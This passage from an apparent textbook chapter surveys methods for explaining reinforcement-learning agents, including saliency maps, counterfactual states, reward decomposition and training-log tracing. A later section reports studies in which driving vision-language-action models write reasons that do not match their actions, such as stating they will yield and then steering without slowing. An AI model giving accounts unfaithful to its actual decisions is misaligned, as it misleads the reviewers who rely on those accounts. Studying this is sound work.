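According to the argument's fourth premise, developers should find out why an agent acts as it does, since neither tests nor proofs can yet rule out every bad surprise. They can start with what the agent observed. For example, if a car brakes under a railway bridge, a developer can hide the bridge's shadow in the camera image and check whether the car still brakes.

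### How to make a saliency map

A saliency map is an image that marks the parts of an observation that most affect the agent's choice. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that play Atari video games from the screen. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the policy on the original frame and record the score it gives each action.
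2. Blur a small patch of the frame.
3. Run the policy on the blurred frame and record the new scores.
4. Colour the patch according to how much the scores changed, then move on to the next patch.

The frames measured 80 by 80 pixels and the team blurred a patch every five pixels, so each map took 256 extra runs of the policy. The saliency of a patch is

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the original frame, I′ is the frame with the patch blurred, and π gives the network's scores for the actions before it converts them to probabilities. The double bars and the exponent mean squaring the change in each score and adding the squares. A second map, for the critic, uses ½ (V(I) − V(I′))², where V is the critic's estimate of future reward.

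The team chose blurring because covering a patch with a grey square would add new edges and colours, which could themselves change the scores. Blurring the ball in the game Pong, for example, mostly makes its position less certain.

Greydanus and colleagues tested the method by building agents with a known fault. They added pixels to the top of each frame that revealed an expert agent's next move, and trained new agents to copy the expert. For a control group, the same pixels had random values. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but in all three games the maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints. This was a favourable test, because the team knew what to look for and the hints were separate from the rest of the game on the screen.

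The maps also helped the team find a fault they had not planted. In the maze game MsPacman, several partly trained agents seemed to track the corridors and ignore the ghosts chasing them. This led the team to look at the reward, and they noticed that an agent lost no points when a ghost caught it. They don't report retraining the agent, but the case is close to what the fourth premise describes, since a developer can change a reward.

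### SARFA and the action that the agent chose

The formula above adds up the changes in all the scores, including those of actions the agent didn't take. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) object to this in *Explain Your Move*. In their chess example, a program moves a bishop to trap two enemy pieces. The program's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it from the board makes every move worse, so earlier methods mark it as important.

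Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), is meant to give a feature a high score only if it matters to the chosen action in particular. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(a) = exp Q(a) / Σ exp Q(b)

The sum runs over all available actions b. The specific effect, Δp, is the drop in the chosen action's share when the feature disappears. For relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen action, recalculates the shares of the remaining actions, and measures how far they shift. The measure, D, is the KL divergence, which appeared earlier as the extra surprise of an observer with the wrong probabilities. SARFA then computes

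K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

K is 1 if the other actions keep their shares, and approaches 0 as those shares shift. S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either is low.

Take a car in the middle lane of a motorway that can move right, stay or move left. Its scores for these actions are 2, 1 and 0, so it moves right. The table shows what happens when a developer hides one feature at a time. (The figures are invented, and they serve as both raw scores and Q-values.)

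| Hidden feature | Right | Stay | Left | Squared-change formula | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 | | | | |
| Exit sign over the right lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Van in the left lane | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Rain | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Hiding the van raises the score for moving left from 0 to 3, so the squared-change formula gives ½ × 3² = 4.5. The share of moving right falls from 0.665 to 0.245, a Δp of 0.42. Between the other two actions, the share of staying falls from 0.73 to 0.12 and the share of moving left rises from 0.27 to 0.88. D is therefore 0.83 and K is 0.55, and the harmonic mean of 0.42 and 0.55 is 0.48.

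The two methods rank the features in opposite orders. The rain lowers every score by 2, so it doesn't affect which lane the car picks. The older formula still ranks it first, while SARFA correctly gives it zero importance.

SARFA's preference for the exit sign over the van is harder to defend. Without the van, the car would have moved left. A passenger who asks "why right and not left?" is asking for a contrastive explanation, and the van is the answer. SARFA rates the van lower because the van affects the decision through the score of the foil, the action not taken. Many good reasons for a driving decision also concern the action not taken. For example, a car brakes for a cyclist mainly because driving on would be terrible, since braking has little appeal in itself.

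The scores also depend on the units of the reward. In the overtaking example at the start, the Q-values were 127 for overtaking and 100 for following. Suppose hiding a feature cuts the 127 to 110, which removes most of the agent's preference for overtaking. The share of overtaking still stays above 0.9999, so the feature's SARFA score is close to zero. If the designers divided every reward by ten, the agent would make the same choices, but the feature would score 0.34.

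Puri and colleagues compared the maps with the pieces that strong chess players considered important in 100 puzzles. SARFA matched these choices better than two earlier methods, and its maps also helped other players solve puzzles. However, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that such a comparison measures agreement with human reasoning. A program could find the experts' move for reasons no expert would give, and a faithful map would then differ from the experts' choices.

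### Stories that fail when the game changes

A saliency map shows where an agent's scores are sensitive, and people tend to add their own explanation of why the agent acts as it does. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the ball then bounces around behind the wall and hits many bricks. Saliency maps can mark the tunnel strongly, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

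*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims that researchers in 11 papers had based on saliency maps. In 40 of these claims, the researchers used the map to explain the agent's behaviour. They reported a further experiment for only three of the 46.

The team then tested three such explanations by changing the game state in rebuilt versions of Breakout and another Atari game, Amidar, which let an experimenter set the position of every object. The game itself draws the altered screen. It would never draw a screen with one blurred patch, so a network's response to a blurred screen may be poor evidence of how it normally behaves.

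In Breakout, the researchers moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways. An agent that recognised tunnels should have been about as sensitive to the tunnel in its new place as in its old one. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern of salience.

In Amidar, the player covers a board of passages while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as salient as the player's figure, so perhaps the agent used the score to keep track of its route. The researchers froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's performance to very different degrees but hardly altered the saliency maps, so a developer with only the maps could not have told a harmless change from a damaging one.

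Across 1,000 frames of Amidar, an enemy's saliency had little or no relation to its distance from the player, and moving enemies closer made almost no difference. These results did not support the third explanation, that the agent pays more attention to nearby enemies, which the researchers had themselves formed by watching the saliency maps.

These experiments covered one training method and two games. The Breakout test also compares saliency maps only with each other, and doesn't check whether the agent still steered the ball towards the moved tunnel. The agent may have learned to aim at tunnels on one side only. In that case, a developer who relied on the first map would have wrongly concluded that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses, which a developer then has to test by other means.

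### The shortcut in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents whose decisions people can read. Each agent starts with a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distances between them, and chooses an action with a decision tree that imitates a small network. One agent played Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, against an opponent controlled by the game's own program. In the example the team inspected, the agent based its decision on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

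The shortcut works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. The correlation between their heights was 99.6%, so the paddle's height is a very good estimate of the ball's. The paddle may even be more reliable to track than the ball, since the ball flickers on the screen.

Delfosse and colleagues then tested ordinary deep RL agents that had learned from the screen image. In the normal game, these agents scored 16.4 on average, compared with 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random play. When the team made the opponent invisible but kept it playing, the agents did about as badly as random play.

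Hiding the opponent's paddle makes the screen unfamiliar, which might hurt the performance of even an agent that follows the ball. A second version of the game avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible and stopping it after it returns the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that performance drops in this version too. Since the ball is also visible, the result is good evidence that the agents depend on the opponent's paddle.

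Saliency maps would not have shown the shortcut. For these agents, they marked the ball and both paddles, as you would expect of a sensible player. The maps correctly showed that the agents responded to the opponent's paddle, but they couldn't show why. An agent can use that paddle for a good reason, to send the ball where the opponent can't reach it, or for a bad one, to guess where the ball is, and its scores are sensitive to the same pixels in both cases.

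Greydanus and colleagues had obtained a different map from their own Pong agent. As the ball approached, this agent seemed to attend to little except its own paddle, and "not even the ball". They concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that beats this particular opponent. Their explanation correctly implies that the agent may fail against another opponent, but it gives a different reason. Both maps may be right about their own agents, which learned by different algorithms. Greydanus and colleagues' agent also had a memory, and their method blurs only the current frame, so the agent may have retained the ball's approximate position from earlier frames.

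Making the agents readable led to a repair. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which could play with or without a visible opponent.

### What later work has changed

Later researchers have mostly accepted Atrey and colleagues' objection and tried to check saliency maps with experiments. Huber and colleagues tested five methods, including SARFA and the blurring method, on agents for four Atari games. In one test they scrambled the network's layers, starting with the output layer, and recomputed the map each time. A map that depends on what the agent learned should change a great deal. The map from the original blurring method depended only weakly on the output layer.

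One possible reason is that the squared-change formula ignores which change belongs to which action. In the motorway example, swapping the labels "right" and "left" on the network's outputs would send the car the other way, but the features would still score 2, 4.5 and 6.

In another test, Huber and colleagues began with a completely obscured frame and uncovered its pixels, starting with those the map marked as most salient. If the map is faithful, the agent's original preference should return quickly. Each method's performance varied considerably depending on whether the test measured the value of the agent's situation or the advantage of its chosen action over the others, so a developer has to decide which of the two the map should explain.

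Such tests also alter the image, so they share a weakness with the maps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, notes that the results are sensitive to the size of the altered regions and what replaces them.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single saliency map with totals for each object. The team adds up the saliency of all the pixels in an object, averages over the same 50 frames, and repeats this throughout training. Because the frames don't change, a change in the totals must come from the network and not from an object's size or colour. The totals helped the team find agents that relied too much on redundant senses in simulations of human movement. The team also tested the agents' behaviour, because they think attention alone can't establish that a policy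 uses a feature.

Blüml and colleagues look for shortcuts by modifying games instead of using maps. Most of the changes in their collection, HackAtari, should make a game no harder for people. In Freeway, for instance, a chicken has to cross a road, and in the modified version the cars stand still. About 130 people each practised one original game and then tried a modified version. Their average performance improved in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the type of deep RL agent that coped best, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them.

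Blüml and colleagues argue that only changing the game can explicitly expose a shortcut. This seems right for confirming a shortcut, but in Pong the researchers got the idea of what to change from a readable agent.

### Changed states that lead to another action

A counterfactual state is a changed version of the agent's situation in which it would have acted differently. In Pong, this might be the same screen with the opponent's paddle ten pixels higher, where the agent moves up instead of down. Such an explanation is easier to check than an interpretation of a saliency map, because anyone can put the agent in the changed state and see what it does. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) describes earlier methods that use generative models to produce these states as realistic game screens.

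However, the agent may have been unable to reach the changed state. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a car that crashes into another vehicle on a motorway. The car would have avoided the crash if it had been in the lane to its left or right. But another vehicle occupied the left lane, so the car could only have moved right. Each counterfactual state shows a single moment, so a reader can't tell from it which lane the car could have entered.

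### ACTER and the actions before a crash

Gajcin and Dusparic propose ACTER, a method that changes the agent's earlier actions. It goes back a fixed number of steps before the crash, five in the motorway task, and searches for another sequence of actions that avoids the crash under the same traffic conditions. In the lane example, moving left leads to a different collision, so ACTER rejects that sequence and can offer one that moves right. The car drives through every state in the new sequence, so each is reachable, at least in the simulator.

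ACTER searches for sequences that change few actions, change them only slightly, and alter recent actions rather than earlier ones. The sequences should also still work when the other vehicles behave differently. These aims can conflict, since an early lane change may be safer while a late one changes less of the drive. ACTER therefore uses an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with slightly altered copies of the original sequence, combines and mutates them over several generations, and keeps those that no other sequence beats on all the aims. The user receives several options, such as slowing down or changing lanes.

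The researchers ran an RL driving agent for 1,000 episodes, and it crashed in 247 of them. ACTER found a way to avoid 89% of these crashes. The best of five simpler methods, which could change only one action, avoided 53%. On average, ACTER's action sequences had an 85% chance of still avoiding the crash when the other traffic varied. In the 11% of crashes for which ACTER found no solution, either the crash was already unavoidable or the search missed a way to avoid it. With five possible actions at each of five steps, there are only 3,125 sequences, so a developer could find out which by trying them all.

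ACTER can show that the car could have moved right, but not why it didn't. The search replaces the policy's choices without examining how the policy made them, so it would work equally well on a human driver's crash in the same simulator. A developer gets a useful example for testing or training, but still has to find the fault.

In a study with 60 people, ACTER's explanations did not help participants diagnose new crashes. Half the participants learned from these explanations, and the other half saw only which past action to change, not what to change it to. Both groups later identified the right action in about 42% of cases. The ACTER group found a way to prevent the crash in 17% of cases, and the other group did so in 18.5%. The ACTER group was more confident that it understood the agent.

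### STACHE and the extent of a decision

STACHE, the method of Elashkin and Grumberg, also uses changed states, which it searches exhaustively. It is designed for problems in which a state is a short list of separate variables, called factors. In the game Taxi, the factors are the taxi's row and column on a five-by-five grid, the passenger's location and the destination. Moving the taxi one square counts as a distance of 1, and so does changing the passenger's location or the destination to any other value.

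For a given decision, STACHE finds a robustness region, the set of states that can be reached from the original state through a series of single changes, with the agent's action staying the same at every step. STACHE also finds the minimal counterfactuals, the states closest to the original in which the agent acts differently.

The search starts at the original state and queries the policy in each neighbouring state. If the action is the same, the neighbour joins the region and the search continues to its neighbours. If the action differs, the search records the neighbour as a counterfactual and goes no further in that direction. The search checks nearer states first, so it can't miss the smallest change that alters the action. STACHE's results are exact because it queries the policy itself rather than a surrogate (a simpler copy).

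In one example, the taxi is at the passenger's location and a fully trained agent picks the passenger up. The region contains only three states, which differ in the destination. If the taxi or the passenger is one step away, the agent correctly drives instead, since a pickup works only where the passenger is. In another example, the taxi still has to reach the passenger, and the agent goes south. This region contains 125 states, a quarter of the game's total. A half-trained agent in the same position goes north, away from the passenger, and its region contains only that one state.

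Even a bad decision can have a large region. At the passenger's location, an untrained agent drove into a wall, and the region for that decision contained nine states, three times as many as the region for the correct pickup. Someone who knows the task has to judge whether a decision should hold in many states or only a few.

The exact search works only if states are discrete. A car's speed could be 50 km/h, 50.1 or 50.01, so there is no next speed to try. A developer can divide speed into steps, but their size then affects which change counts as the smallest. Images are discrete but have far too many neighbours. An 80-by-80 frame has up to 12,800 neighbours in which one pixel is a shade lighter or darker, and about 82 million states lie two such changes away. Most of these changes would mean nothing to people. Elashkin and Grumberg provide a faster version that stops once it finds the nearest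 counterfactuals, but this helps only when they are close to the original state. STACHE also assumes that the agent always takes the same action in the same state, which excludes agents that draw their actions at random, such as the *DeepCrawl* enemies.

STACHE does not solve the problem of unreachable states. Its search covers all 500 of Taxi's states, although only 404 can occur in the game. A counterfactual in an unreachable state does not help someone who wants to know how to avoid a crash.

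A developer looking for a shortcut, though, may need an unreachable state. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle is nearly always level with the ball, so an agent that follows the paddle looks much like one that follows the ball. To tell them apart, a developer has to put the paddle where the game would not put it, as Langosco and colleagues had to move CoinRun's coin away from the wall. If a developer described the Pong screen by the positions of the ball and paddles, STACHE could shift the opponent's paddle alone, then the ball alone, and record which shift changes the agent's move. ACTER considers only states that the agent could have reached by acting differently, so it would be unlikely to run this test.

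## Explaining an action by what the agent expects and what it was trained on

A developer can move the paddles on a Pong screen to learn what an agent responds to, but not what it expects to gain by responding. Many RL agents already compute that expectation as a Q-value, which is a single number that combines everything the designers reward or penalise, over the agent's whole future.

### Splitting the Q-value by kind of reward

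Reward decomposition keeps the kinds of reward separate. Before training, the designers divide the reward into named parts that add up to the original, such as speed, comfort and collisions. The agent learns a Q-value for each part and chooses the action with the highest sum:

Q = Q(speed) + Q(comfort) + Q(collisions)

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers first split rewards this way to make agents learn faster and only later used the parts to explain decisions.

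The parts add up correctly only if they are all based on the same future driving. If the speed part were based on the car always taking the fastest action from now on, and the collision part on it always taking the safest, their sum would correspond to a drive that no car could make.

In the example at the start, overtaking had a Q-value of 127 and following had 100. Suppose the designers add a comfort term. Overtaking loses 8 points for its sharp lane changes, and following loses half a point per second because the car keeps braking behind the slow vehicle. With a discount factor of 0.9, the half-point losses add up to 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 points.

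| Kind of reward | Overtake | Follow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 147 | 100 | +47 |
| Comfort | −8 | −5 | −3 |
| Collisions | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Total | 119 | 95 | +24 |

The last column shows why the agent overtakes instead of following. It expects 47 more points for speed, which outweigh the 23 it expects to lose on comfort and collisions. Saulières calls this full list a reward difference explanation and also describes a shorter form, the minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the fewest advantages needed to outweigh all the disadvantages. Here that is speed alone, so a developer who read only the shorter form would miss the collision figure.

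Developers most need to know the expected loss from collisions. The penalty for a collision is 1,000 points, so an expected loss of 20 means the agent accepts a one-in-fifty chance of a crash. The original totals of 127 and 100 did not show this risk.

The parts of the expected reward can also expose a bad assumption in the simulator. A car trained among simulated drivers who always stop in time would expect no loss from collisions when it brakes hard. An engineer who saw this could recognize that real drivers sometimes hit the car in front, and correct the simulator before release.

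Designers name the parts, though, and the names may not describe what the agent pursues. CoinRun has only one reward, for reaching the coin, so a decomposition would label all the reward the agent expects as "coin", even if the agent ignores the coin and runs to the right. The values are also estimates from training, so an agent that has never encountered a cyclist may expect no collision with one.

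Milani and colleagues add that people need further explanation before they can act on reward-based explanations. One option is a saliency map for each part of the reward, which could show whether the collision value depends on the oncoming lane or on something irrelevant.

Splitting the reward takes some work, but it need not harm learning. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) found that an agent with separate Q-values learned about as well as an ordinary one in a highway driving simulation. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model splits the reward by reading the reward function's code, identifying the parts and rewriting the function to return each one separately.

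### Splitting the Q-value by time

Dividing 20 by 1,000 gave the right crash probability only because the crash would happen immediately. If the crash were ten seconds away, discounting would shrink the penalty from 1,000 points to 349, so an expected loss of 20 would mean a crash probability of nearly 6%. To interpret an expected loss, a developer has to know when the agent expects it to occur.

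Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, propose a method that supplies this information, Temporal Reward Decomposition. In their example, a drone can fly down a path with four coins worth 1 point each or up a path with a treasure chest worth 4 points at the end. The discount factor is 0.95. Flying down has a Q-value of 3.52 and flying up has 3.26, which makes the two options look similar. The modified agent instead outputs a list, or vector, of the discounted rewards it expects at each step:

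- Down: [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81]
- Up: [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26]

Both paths are worth 4 points before discounting. The drone flies down only because it gets most of the coins earlier, and it would switch to the chest if it were worth more than about 4.33 points.

The elements of each vector add up to the Q-value because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the amounts depend on one another. If R₀, R₁ and R₂ are the rewards at successive steps and E means the average over everything that might happen, then

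E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …] = E[R₀] + E[γR₁] + E[γ²R₂] + …

The left side is the Q-value, and each term on the right is one element of the vector. Since the network can't have infinitely many outputs, the last element combines all the rewards beyond a chosen number of steps. It is impossible to recover the vector from 3.52 alone, because many vectors have the same sum.

For the overtaking car without its comfort term, the vectors would begin as follows:

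- Overtake: [−5.3, 13.2, 11.9, …]
- Follow: [10, 9, 8.1, …]

All the danger falls in the first second. After that, overtaking earns more than following in every second, and its running total passes following's in the sixth. A developer could then ask whether a few metres of progress are worth the danger.

An ordinary agent needs retraining before it can produce such vectors. Towers and colleagues enlarge the network's output and train each element separately. For example, the reward the agent expects two steps from now should match, after discounting, the reward it expects one step ahead once it has taken the next step. Training only the sum of the elements did not produce the right individual values.

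The team started with trained agents for three Atari games. Retraining took about seven hours on one graphics processor, and the new agents ran about 10% fewer steps per second. In the configuration with published final scores, the new agents, after millions of extra training steps, scored slightly higher than the originals in all three games.

However, retraining produces a new agent, which chooses its actions by adding up the numbers in the vectors. If a developer releases the original agent instead, the vectors describe a copy whose Q-values are close but not identical. Many other RL agents choose actions with a separate policy network and use value estimates only for training. Decomposing those estimates would explain the critic that produces them, which in CoinRun was a poor guide to where the agent would stop.

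Comparing vectors can also show that a decision hardly matters. In the submarine game Seaquest, firing at once brought an early peak in expected reward, and waiting brought a similar peak slightly later. The two forecasts then converged, which suggests that the agent would have fired a moment later if it had waited.

Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, uses a language model to write sentences summarising the vectors for people who don't know RL. He reports that users did better with his time-based explanations than with two baselines.

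### Tracing a decision to a bad experience

A developer can't tell from a Q-value of −20 for collisions which collisions taught the agent to expect that loss. *D'BEAST*, published in November 2026, searches the training log for them. Irfan and colleagues recorded every update to the Q-table of their simulated driving agent. They labelled an update a bad experience if it involved an event such as leaving the road, touching the lane edge or failing to yield to a pedestrian.

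They then rebuilt the table by replaying the log in three ways. The first replay keeps everything and reproduces the trained agent exactly. The second leaves out the bad experiences. The third keeps them but removes their penalties, so the agent still learns that it left the road and that the drive ended there, but loses no points for it.

The agent trained in six stages, and each replay changed the experiences in only one stage. The table shows how many of 40 test drives reached the goal in the three stages where the replays differed most. In the other three stages, the results differed by at most two drives.

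| Stage | Full log | Without bad experiences | Without their penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop of road | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Removing only the penalties did at least as much damage as removing the whole experience. The agent still received points for the progress it made on the way to the edge of the road, with no penalty to offset them.

To explain single decisions, Irfan and colleagues looked at the two seconds before an altered agent failed and picked the last moment when the original agent would have acted differently. This gave 47 distinct decisions. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that the original agent needed to choose as it did. In 46 cases, removing such a group or its penalties made the agent choose the failing agent's action. A single experience was enough in 25 cases. Removing the same number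 of unrelated bad experiences never changed the choice.

One of these decisions is the agent's choice, described at the start, to brake and steer left instead of driving straight. In training episode 435, it had driven straight in the same state and left the road, which lowered the value of driving straight from 41.65 to 32.53. The agent prefers "left and brake" by 6.14 points with this experience in the log, but prefers driving straight by 1.49 without it. If the experience stays but its penalty is removed, the agent still prefers to brake, but only by 0.48, so most of the preference comes from the penalty for that one road departure.

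This answer is specific, and a developer can check it. If the car left the road in episode 435 because of a fault in the simulator, the agent learned to brake there for a bad reason. The answer also shows that the choice is fragile, since without that one accident, training might have produced an agent that drives straight on.

The team also let the original agent take over from failing agents at the explained moment. It reached the goal in three of nine valid runs, and in none of them without the experiences in question. In the other six, the car left the road within four steps of the takeover, too soon for the agent to recover.

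The method's main limit is that this agent is a lookup table, not a neural network. Removing one update from a table affects one entry and any later updates that used it, so a computer can replay the consequences exactly. In a neural network, each update changes weights that many situations share, so a developer would have to either retrain the network for every question or estimate the effect and then check the estimate.

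Even for the table, the replays don't show what would happen if the agent trained again without its accidents, because it would then explore differently. The bad experiences made up about 22% of the updates in the full task, and the team did not test removing an equal number of ordinary ones. The agent's two best actions were also often almost tied, so a single experience could more easily change its choice.

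### A language model that questions a simulator

Another way to explain an action is to ask what would have happened if the other drivers had behaved differently. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) present AXIS, which has a language model query a driving simulator to find out. The model can add or remove a vehicle, make a vehicle act differently from a given moment, or look up what a vehicle was doing. The simulator runs each case and returns the result as text. After at most ten rounds, the model writes an explanation.

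In one scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows sharply to turn right, and the car changes to the left lane. When a user asks why, the language model can change the scenario in the simulator. If it keeps the car in its lane, the car has to slow down, and if it removes the other vehicle, the car doesn't change lanes. The model can then conclude that the other vehicle caused the lane change. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 gave the plausible but wrong explanation that the vehicle had moved ahead and created space.

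Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios. The explanations scored 0.23 to 0.64 points higher for correctness, on a five-point scale, than those the same models gave without the simulator. With four of the five models, the explanations also helped a judge predict where the car was going. With GPT-4.1, for example, accuracy rose from 59% to 73%. Accuracy in predicting the car's next action rose for two models and fell for three.

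Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged all these tests, and no people took part. The comparison also favoured AXIS, because the researchers chose its best explanation from several rounds using the judge's own scores for preference and correctness. The standard errors were about 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the smaller gains in correctness could be due to chance.

AXIS did worst in situations where developers most need help. When another driver behaved irrationally, the models mostly ignored it and never queried what would happen if someone broke the rules. When a building hid a vehicle, the models either missed it or treated every other vehicle as hidden.

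The simulated cars also used search algorithms to plan their routes, so the results don't show how well AXIS would explain a policy trained by RL. For such a policy, the simulator would have to run the real network and model the other drivers well. Even then, AXIS could show that the car reacts to a vehicle but not which part of the observation the network used.

### Driving models that write their own reasons

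Some driving systems produce their own explanations. A vision-language-action model receives camera images, writes a short account of its reasoning, and then outputs a path for the car. One example is Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from Nvidia refined with RL. Such accounts are easy to read, but a model could write a sensible reason and choose its path for a different one.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Both kinds scored about 92 out of 100 over three seconds of simulated driving. Replacing the decision in the written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene hardly changed the score. The researchers also mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded movement. In every sample they inspected, the model still reasoned correctly from the images but planned a path the other way, for example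 to the right when its reasoning called for a left turn.

However, a model with no camera images also scored about 92, so most of the test drives were evidently predictable from the car's speed, recent movement and route. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning matters when the right path depends on something visible in the street, although the mirrored drives do show that the text and the path can disagree.

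Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested existing models instead of training their own. They edited a model's reasoning, for instance by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked whether the unedited path ended on the side the model had stated. The table gives results for three models on the same set of drives.

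| Model | Path ends on the stated side | Effect of changing the decision in the text | Effect of deleting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 19% | 0.2% |

(The effects are percentages of the effect of blanking the cameras.)

AutoVLA usually drives the way it states it will, as it did in 187 of 202 cases on another dataset. But deleting the text it generates changes its path more than reversing the text's meaning does. The text and the path may agree mainly because both depend on the same images and driving instructions. So agreement alone can't show that the car acts for the stated reason.

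For Alpamayo 1.5, the meaning of the text affects the path. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) cites a separate simulator study that also found that this model's reasoning shapes its actions. Yet the model's stated direction predicted which side the path ended on no better than chance.

That result may exaggerate the mismatch, because on a road that bends right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it started. Yu and colleagues found that automatic checks worked better when they measured the path relative to the lane. They also had people label 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations. One third were unreliable, usually because they described something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the path. Explanations were least reliable where the model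 had to judge lanes and gaps, and only 16 of 42 explanations of lane changes were reliable.

Developers can train a model to make its text and path agree, and *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists several methods that reward this. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), Foutter, Cercola and colleagues trained a separate network to detect contradictions between the scene, the reasoning and the path, and used its scores as a reward. On drives in Germany, the reasoning was consistent throughout in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The paths became about 4% less accurate.

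The team then added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 real scenes. The new model recognised the hazard and responded because of it in only 7.6% of cases, against 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo 1.5 generated a statement that it would yield, then steered without slowing down. Foutter and colleagues also acknowledge that a perfectly consistent account can still be a rationalisation if the network computes the path without using the text.

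A model that gives the right reasons may not drive well either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if they changed. Across models, accuracy on these questions was not statistically related to how well the planned paths adapted to the changes.

### What an unfaithful account does to a reviewer

A reviewer might watch a car stop for a school bus and read that it stopped because the bus's red lights were flashing, when the network had responded only to the car in front, which had also stopped. The reviewer would approve the behaviour, and the car would drive past the next bus when there was no car in front. Without the written explanation, the reviewer might have asked for a test with no car in front.

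The model's account is evidence of the cause only if a different cause would have led to a different account. Suppose a reviewer is 50% sure that the car responds to the lights. If the model mentions the lights nine times in ten when the car responds to them and one time in ten when it doesn't, a mention should raise the reviewer's confidence to 90%. If the model mentions the lights nine times in ten whatever the cause, a mention should leave that confidence at 50%, but a reviewer who wrongly assumes that the account is faithful will still end up 90% sure.

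An explanation that contradicts the car's manoeuvre is less dangerous than one that fits the manoeuvre but gives the wrong cause, because someone can notice the mismatch. Among the reliable explanations that Yu and colleagues studied, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is a useful warning, though false alarms were common. A wrong cause gives no such warning, so the reviewer has to change the supposed cause and see whether the car still acts the same way.

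Developers can also limit what the written account can do. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026), a language model only records facts about the scene, such as the colour of a traffic light or the distance to the vehicle ahead. A separate planner proposes paths, and a fixed rule rejects any that conflict with those facts. A reviewer can look up the fact that caused each rejection and compare it with the camera image.

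The check raised the planner's score on a set of difficult drives by 2.4 points. The planner scored 2.0 points higher with the check than with a control that changed the same drives without using the facts, but this difference could be due to chance. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the difference was a clearer 3.6 points. Jain and colleagues also gave the facts to two trained components and found no detectable benefit.

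The language model often got important facts wrong. The version used for these tests missed about a third of the red lights in real images. If it misses a red light, the rule won't reject a path for running it, and the log will contain no intervention for a reviewer to question.

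## Explaining a whole policy and finding where it fails

Explaining a single decision helps only if someone looks at the right one. A driving agent can make thousands of decisions an hour, far more than a reviewer could study, so developers also use methods that describe a whole policy or pick out the moments that deserve attention.

### Clips of the decisions that matter most

A reviewer could simply watch recordings of the agent, but most of a drive is uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, present a program that picks a few clips for the reviewer. For each state the agent meets in simulation, the program calculates

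I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

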